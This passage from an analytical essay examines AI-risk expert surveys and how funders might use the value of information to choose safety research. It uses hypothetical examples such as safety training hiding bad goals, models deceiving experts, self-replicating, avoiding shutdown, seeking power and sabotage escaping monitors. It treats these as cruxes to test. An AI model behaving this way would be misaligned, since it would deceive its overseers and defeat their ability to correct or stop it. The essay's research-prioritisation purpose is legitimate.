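A third survey produced much higher figures than either. In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of them each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Most of this gap may come from the definitions, because the MIT and Queensland survey counted a million deaths or $100bn in losses as a catastrophe, while LEAP required more than 800 million deaths.

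Answers to LEAP's question about smaller disasters support this explanation. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031, which is not far from the other study's figures. Superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 70%, so their doubts about extinction don't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

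### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP asked panelists in its first wave to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no option that matched their view, and might come to see the slow scenario as the least a reasonable person would expect.

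One of LEAP's researchers, writing in a personal capacity, replied that panelists chose the scenario that "best" matched their expectations, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The researcher said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people had even complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. But the researcher agreed that the report should have said "best matching" when it gave the results as probabilities, and the institute added those words.

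The critic's objection now looks wrong on mathematics. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, but Todd reports that they had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The critic may still be right about household robots. Neither side tested how much the wording affected the answers. The institute could test this by offering a fourth, slower scenario to a random half of the panel.

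A more technical objection led to a larger correction. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, but the institute had reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that the percentage of panelists who would choose "rapid" is not the same as the probability of rapid progress.

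Suppose Ben is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030, so he answers 60%. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody will. She might answer 60%, which is the average share she expects, or 100%, which is the most likely share. Ana and Ben could give the same answer while expecting very different futures, and nobody could recover Ana's probability from her answer without knowing which method she used. The institute changed its report to describe the 23% as a predicted share of panelists.

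This affects how useful the scenarios are as a crux. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and raise it to 10% if progress were rapid. If rapid progress had a 23% chance, learning whether it happened would provide 3.4% of the maximum belief VOI, more than the median member of either 2023 group got from any question resolving by 2030. If rapid progress had a 10% chance, the figure would be only 1.2%.

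Strict wording can also exclude events that seem relevant. In its ninth wave, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

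Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains instead that the institute's summary of the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more confident about AI forecasting than the full report did. Funders who use LEAP should therefore read the exact questions, not just the summaries.

### An audience that changed its mind

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same anonymous survey before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

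Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change in points |
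|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were about as worried as people who didn't. The event left the newcomers more worried than the others. The fall in worry among experts is weak evidence because only two people account for it. The evidence for the rest of the pattern is much stronger, and it fits the other studies, in which people who already knew the arguments rarely changed their views much.

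The newcomers' response is a poor guide to how skeptics might respond to research. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate started at 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. They also heard arguments rather than the results of a new experiment.

The design has other weaknesses. Soares both gave the talk and coauthored the study, so some people may have raised their answers to please him. The survey asked about earlier familiarity only at the end, so people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little. Confidence also rose, most among the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of real updating, but an hour with one persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not the speaker was right. They report answers only from that evening,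 so the study can't show whether the newcomers' new estimates lasted.

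## Choosing research by the decisions it could change

The decision value of information is how much better a choice is likely to turn out because the chooser will learn an answer first. If no answer would change what a foundation funds, the value to that foundation is zero, even if the answer would greatly change its beliefs about AI risk.

Decision analysts have defined the value of information in several ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* reports that Robert Schlaifer used the expected gain in money. Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer later used the expected gain in utility, which accounts for attitudes to risk, and Ronald Howard used the most a decision-maker should pay for the information. For a risk-neutral funder, the three definitions are equivalent. The expected value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning the truth for certain before choosing,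 while the expected value of sample information is the expected gain from a study that gives imperfect evidence about it.

### A choice between two programs

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programs. Program A would build tools that search AI models for hidden goals. Program B would monitor what models do. Hypothesis H is that safety training hides bad goals instead of removing them. By the foundation's own measure, A would do 10 units of good if H is true and 2 if it is false, while B would do 4 either way. A is therefore the better choice if the foundation thinks H is more than 25% likely.

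Before choosing, the foundation could pay for a test of H that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether H is true or false. The table shows what the test is worth to a foundation that initially gives H a 30% chance of being true and to one that gives it 2%.

| | Starts at 30% | Starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of A | 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Payoff of B | 4 | 4 |
| Choice without more information | A | B |
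| Expected payoff with perfect information | 5.8 | 4.12 |
| **Value of perfect information** | **1.4** | **0.12** |
| Chance of a positive test | 38% | 21% |
| Probability of H after a positive test | 63% | 7.5% |
| Probability of H after a negative test | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected payoff with the test | 5.16 | 4 |
| **Value of the test** | **0.76** | **0** |

The calculations for the first foundation are as follows:

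- With perfect information, it funds A if H is true and B if not: (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 4) = 5.8. Subtracting the 4.4 it expects already leaves 1.4.
- With the test, it funds A after a positive result, when A's expected payoff is 7.05, and B after a negative one: (0.38 × 7.05) + (0.62 × 4) = 5.16. Subtracting 4.4 leaves 0.76.

A positive test nearly quadruples the second foundation's estimate of H, but 7.5% is still well below 25%, so it funds B whatever the result. The test therefore has no value for this choice, even though it would score about 17% of the maximum belief VOI for this foundation, with H as the ultimate question. That share is higher than the median participant in either 2023 group got from their own best question. To change the foundation's choice, a positive result would have to multiply the odds on H by more than 16. A test that detects hidden goals 80% of the time could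 do that only if its false alarm rate were below 5%.

Foundations that start with a high probability also gain nothing from the test. One that starts at 80% would still be at 50% after a negative result and would still fund A. The test can change the decision only for foundations that start between about 8% and 57%.

The value of a study also depends on the funder's attitude to risk. Jablonowski (2008), in *Using Decision Trees to Teach Value of Information Concepts*, describes a project with a 15% chance of earning $500 and an 85% chance of losing $100. An imperfect forecast of its success is worth $12 to a risk-neutral investor but nothing to a cautious one, who would turn the project down even after a favorable forecast. A foundation that is strongly averse to funding failures should therefore check, before paying for a study, whether it would act on a favorable result.

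### Cost, delay and who would act

The 0.76 is what the first foundation would gain if the test were free and instant. Suppose the programs' payoffs arrive evenly over ten years and the test takes two. If the foundation funds nothing while it waits, it loses a fifth of the payoff and expects 4.13, less than the 4.4 it would expect from funding A now without testing. If it funds A in the meantime and switches after a negative result, it expects 5.01, so the test is worth 0.61 before subtracting the test's cost. If changes in AI would make both programs obsolete after three years, the test would help for only one of those years and would be worth about 0.08.

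Several funders may use the same result. Suppose six foundations face this choice with equal budgets. Three start at 30%, two at 2% and one at 80%. Only the three at 30% could act on the study, so a funder should multiply its value to one of them by three.

The foundations at 2% may still want someone to run the test. They expect a foundation that funds A to get only 2.16 from it, when B would yield 4, and they think there is a 79% chance that the test will come out negative and make that foundation switch to B. They estimate that an instant test is worth 1.54 for each foundation at 30%, about twice what that foundation itself would expect to gain. Skeptics whose own grants wouldn't change can therefore have good reason to help pay for the test. The foundations at 30% have no such reason to pay for it on the skeptics' behalf, because the result would not change what the skeptics do.

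### Health research

Health economists have used these calculations on real proposals. In *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) valued two possible studies of a program to let people in Malawi test themselves for HIV. On the evidence available at the time, the program would save about 1.88 million years of healthy life, compared with about 1.78 million if the same money went to other HIV services, a net gain of 108,000 years. But the program would do net harm if it cost more than about $10 per eligible person, or if it led to diagnoses for fewer than 5% of eligible people.

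| Net years of healthy life gained by the research | One-year study of costs | Three-year study of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| If the results arrived at once | 89,400 | 41,700 |
| If the program runs during the study | 66,400 | 12,400 |
| If the program waits for the results | 67,000 | −19,900 |

Each study had a 33% chance of reversing the decision, but the cost study was worth more than twice as much as the outcomes study, even before accounting for delay, because a wrong decision about costs would do more damage. Waiting three years for the outcomes study would do more harm than never commissioning it. These figures are upper limits, since Woods and colleagues assumed each study would remove all doubt about what it measured.

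The results also depend on how else Malawi could use the money. Woods and colleagues assumed that $500 spent on other HIV services would save one year of healthy life. At $138, an estimate for Malawi's health spending in general, the program would not be worthwhile even under optimistic assumptions. Neither study would then have any value, because the health ministry, like the foundation at 2%, would make the same choice whatever it learned.

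The method can also show which unknowns matter. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* put the value of perfect information about a test for kidney injury at £66m over ten years. Learning how ratings of patients' quality of life affect the choice was worth nothing, while learning whether early treatment prevents the injury was worth £5m. Researchers can compare designs for a single trial in the same way, since a larger trial costs more but leaves less uncertainty. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* notes that such analyses have usually supplemented the standard sample-size calculation, not replaced it.

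It is less clear that the estimates change committees' decisions. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the method at SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. SWOG's executive committee scored nine proposals, saw estimates of their value ranging from −$2.1bn to $16.5bn, and scored them again. (An estimate could be negative if a trial was likely to encourage the use of an expensive drug.) Eight of the nine scores changed, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection.

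Six scores moved toward the estimate and two moved away from it. The most valuable proposal, for cancers whose original site is unknown, had the worst score before the committee saw the estimates. Its score didn't change afterward, and it ended up tied with the least valuable proposal. The committee also considered feasibility and scientific quality, so this may have been reasonable. No comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing estimates, so some of the changes may have come from scoring them a second time.

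Carlson and colleagues had trouble getting cancer specialists to say how uncertain they were about a treatment. They surveyed whole disease committees instead of just the people proposing the trial, and told them how often past trials had succeeded. An AI safety funder could do the same, because the researchers who propose an experiment are likely to be the most optimistic about it. At the end of the SWOG pilot, 42% of the committee members who responded supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. In an earlier British pilot, committees called the results interesting but did not change their decisions.

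### A market that chose which experiments to repeat

Psychologists and economists have tried using forecasters' bets to choose which studies to run. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues started with 41 social science experiments published between 2015 and 2018. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on whether a repeat of each experiment would find the same effect. They used the price of a bet as the market's estimate of the probability that it would.

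The traders knew in advance that the researchers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the remaining 17. Without the random picks, traders would have had no reason to bet carefully on experiments with mid-range prices. Bets on the two random picks paid 8.5 times as much to compensate for the low odds of selection.

Of the 12 experiments that traders trusted most, ten replicated, compared with four of the 12 they trusted least. Across all 26 repeats, the average price was 58.5% and the replication rate was 54%, so the market was accurate on average. The correlation between price and result was about 0.5. These are good results for a first test, but with so few experiments, the gap between the two groups could be partly luck (p = 0.036).

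The results also depend on what counts as replication. The traders bet on whether the repeat experiment would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. If replication instead means that the new effect is statistically compatible with the original one, six of the 12 most trusted experiments failed, compared with only three of the least trusted. Small original studies meet this second standard more easily because their estimates are imprecise. A funder who runs such a market has to define success before trading opens.

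Holzmeister and colleagues point out that a decision market also needs an objective. They chose the experiments with the highest and lowest prices to test whether the prices were informative. A funder who wanted to learn as much as possible would usually choose experiments with mid-range prices, where the traders were least sure, while one with a decision to make would look for the experiment most likely to change it, whatever its price.

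AI safety funders could use a similar market to choose among cheap experiments, such as small tests on public models. The random picks would be a problem for expensive experiments, because the funder has to be willing to pay for ones it doesn't want. Otherwise traders won't believe that it might run any experiment on the list.

### Forecasts before the study

Simple surveys can provide much of the same information as a market. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reports an experiment in which online workers repeatedly pressed two keys under 15 incentives, and 208 academic experts predicted how hard they would work under each one. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. A funder who asks one trusted adviser which of several experiments will work therefore gives up a lot of accuracy.

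In a more recent study covering many kinds of research, *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on a public prediction platform, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effects well but was too high. Expertise in a field didn't make forecasters more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking the average forecast and giving more weight to people with good records. The finding about expertise may not fully apply to AI, where the virologists, for example, knew things about laboratory work that the superforecasters did not. But it suggests that a forecasting panel shouldn't consist only of specialists in the proposed experiment.

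In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) conclude that only 15 to 30 forecasters should be needed for studies like the three they examined. They suggest that a team with ten possible treatments and the money to test one could use forecasts to see which test would be most informative. They also found that the range of the answer scale can affect the forecasts. The average predicted effect was 0.21 standard deviations when the slider went up to 1, but 0.12 when it went up to 0.5, although almost nobody had chosen the maximum. A funder who compares forecasts for several proposals should therefore use the same scale for all of them.

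These forecasts covered results that arrived soon afterward. To calculate decision value, a funder also has to predict how people will act on the results. Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers responded to research findings and found that they were more receptive to good news than to bad news and tended to ignore the uncertainty. Anyone who assumes that every funder updates by Bayes' rule will therefore mispredict some of the resulting decisions.

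### Which cruxes a grant could answer

The 2023 collaboration ranked its questions by how much the answers would change beliefs, and many of the highest-ranked ones could not be answered by funding research. The table lists ten of the questions, all resolving by 2030, with each group's median score as a percentage of the maximum belief VOI.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | What a research grant could do |
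|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | Run the tests |
| A leading model can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 0.08% | 0.12% | Run the tests |
| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | 0.20% | 0.00% | Hold the contest |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | Pay people to look for one |
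| A useful language model provably never describes violence | 0.49% | 0.00% | Pay people to try to build one |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI because it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% | Test for power-seeking, but not decide how developers respond |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | Ask them |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | Ask them |
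| The United States and China join a well-funded AI safety body | 0.71% | 0.03% | Study how one might work |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | Nothing |

Only the evaluator question scores well with both groups and has an answer researchers could find by running tests. A funder could also pay for work on a theoretical solution to alignment, but a failed attempt would leave the question open. Surveys could show whether superforecasters or alignment researchers have changed their minds, but would not produce the evidence needed to change them. A more useful grant would pay someone to ask those people what evidence would change their minds.

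The skeptics' list is especially discouraging for experimenters. Rosenberg and colleagues give the skeptics' top five questions by absolute VOI, and no laboratory could answer any of them on its own. Two are about what superforecasters will think. The other three depend on whether AI swings an election, whether developers shut down a power-seeking system, and whether governments create a safety body.

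Even for the evaluator question, a grant's value depends on what would happen without it. METR and the UK AI Security Institute already run tests of this kind. If there is an 80% chance that they will settle the question by the same date without the grant, the grant's expected value is at most a fifth of the answer's value. The grant could still be worthwhile if it produced the answer sooner, or if it paid for a version of the test whose results skeptics had agreed beforehand how to interpret.

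### From a crux to an experiment

An experiment that a funder can run this year will usually provide only weak evidence about a crux that resolves in 2030. To estimate what that evidence is worth, the funder also needs each forecaster to estimate how likely the experiment is to come out positive if the crux will resolve yes, and how likely if it will resolve no.

Yael, one of the concerned participants in 2023, gave the evaluator question a 31.5% chance of a yes. She would have put U at 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no. Suppose researchers now test whether a model can copy itself across a small simulated network. Yael thinks the test has a 70% chance of a positive result if the 2030 answer will be yes and a 20% chance if it will be no.

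- Chance of a positive result: (0.315 × 0.7) + (0.685 × 0.2) = 36%
- Chance of a yes in 2030 after a positive result: 0.2205 ÷ 0.3575 = 62%
- Chance of a yes in 2030 after a negative result: 0.0945 ÷ 0.6425 = 15%
- Yael's U after a positive result: (0.62 × 30.5%) + (0.38 × 19.4%) = about 26%
- Yael's U after a negative result: (0.15 × 30.5%) + (0.85 × 19.4%) = about 21%

Yael's estimate would differ by 11 percentage points depending on the answer to the crux, and by about five points depending on the result of the experiment. The experiment would therefore move Yael's estimate about half as far as the crux would, but it has only about a quarter of the belief VOI, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the movement. A funder who assumes that studying a crux is worth nearly as much as resolving it will greatly overestimate the value of most studies.

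This calculation assumes that Yael learns nothing about U from the simulated network except through the evaluator question, and that the 70% and 20% are right. Results often don't carry over well from one setting to another. Vivalt says in her talk *Forecasting research results* that someone who uses a database of earlier evaluations to predict a new development program's effect should expect to be off by more than 100%. A result from one AI model may be a similarly poor guide to the next, so a funder might learn more from a small test on five models than from a large test on one.

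The last step is to ask what Yael would fund differently at a 26% probability of catastrophe than at 21%. The answer may well be nothing, because few choices between safety projects depend on a five-point difference. They are more likely to depend on narrower claims, such as whether safety training hides bad goals or whether monitoring catches sabotage. A funder would therefore do better to start with two grants it is struggling to choose between and ask which finding would change its preference. That finding could be very valuable even if it had almost no effect on anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

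### How AI safety funders choose

Funders mostly rely on the judgment of their staff and reviewers. Actionability comes closest to decision value among the criteria that the UK AI Security Institute uses to sift proposals for its Alignment Project. But a reviewer can call a project actionable without estimating how likely each result is or naming anyone who would act on it.

Coefficient Giving took less time to confirm its grant to Resolution than the 2023 participants spent looking for cruxes. The grant also funds an organization that will choose many experiments over several years, so no single finding could have decided it. Resolution's staff, who will choose those experiments, may have more use for a list of cruxes than Coefficient does.

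Expert rankings, such as the MIT and Queensland survey of AI risks, could help a funder decide which dangers deserve attention, but they don't show which experiments would be worth running. A danger may rank high because everyone already agrees that it is serious, in which case further evidence that it exists might not change any decision. An average ranking also hides the disagreements that crux-finding is supposed to reveal.

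Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, showed an interest in finding cruxes when it paid for the 2023 collaboration. But no AI safety funder appears to have publicly documented a grant that it chose because forecasts showed the research could resolve a crux. A grantmaker may have given the forecasting results some weight without saying so.

A funder could begin with a small trial. Applicants would state what someone would do in response to each possible result, and a panel of 15 to 30 people with different views would forecast the results. Reviewers would make a provisional decision before seeing the forecasts and a final one afterward. If the two decisions were nearly always the same, as they were at SWOG, the funder could stop collecting forecasts for this purpose.

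Thinking Machines Lab suggested an experiment on improving a model's defensive cyber skills more than its offensive ones. A company that sells a training service could use the result to decide what to let customers train for, even if nobody's estimate of extinction risk changed.

### Settling arguments or building safeguards

Some people will object that safety research should build solutions, and that changing a skeptic's forecast makes no AI system safer. The 2023 forecasts partly support this objection. The median concerned participant would have put U at 2% if experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, and at 24% if they didn't. If the solution caused that difference, a grant that raised its chances by one percentage point would cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. Even a perfect measurement of the risk would reduce it only if somebody acted on the result. But the skeptics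 would not have changed their estimates if such a solution appeared, so the two groups also disagree about how much a solution would reduce the risk.

Persuasion may also be unnecessary for some important decisions. Many skeptics in the study considered their own estimates worryingly high. One compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die with a 25% chance and wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response". An experiment that moved this person from 1% to 25% would have a huge belief VOI but, if they meant what they wrote, would not change which policies they support.

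One reply is that people who build solutions still have to choose which ones to build. In the two-program example, the foundation at 30% can raise its expected payoff 17% by running the test before it commits. But the same calculation sometimes supports the objectors, since the foundations at 2% and 80% should skip the test and spend the money on their preferred program.

A second reply is that safety researchers don't control most of the important decisions. A safeguard reduces risk only if AI companies use it, and an expensive one may need a government to require it. If a company's leaders don't believe in the danger, a convincing demonstration of it could do more good than improving a safeguard they aren't using. This argument is strongest when the funder can go beyond "raising awareness" and name the company or agency, the choice it faces and the result that would change that choice.

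The same study can serve both aims. The hidden-goal study would test both whether the danger is real and whether safety training works. Developers need to know whether the training works, however skeptics interpret the evidence about the danger. When two experiments would be equally useful to developers, a funder loses little by choosing the one whose result would also matter to skeptics.

A funder whose main aim is to persuade may be tempted to choose the experiments most likely to look alarming. Eve, the skeptic who suspected that safety groups would have an incentive to report dangerous abilities, would then have good reason to discount the results. Suppose a laboratory runs ten tests of a harmless model, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and publishes only the alarming results. It will have at least one false alarm to publish about 65% of the time. Readers who know this should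 give a single alarming report very little weight. They would learn much more if the funder required the laboratory to publish all ten results.
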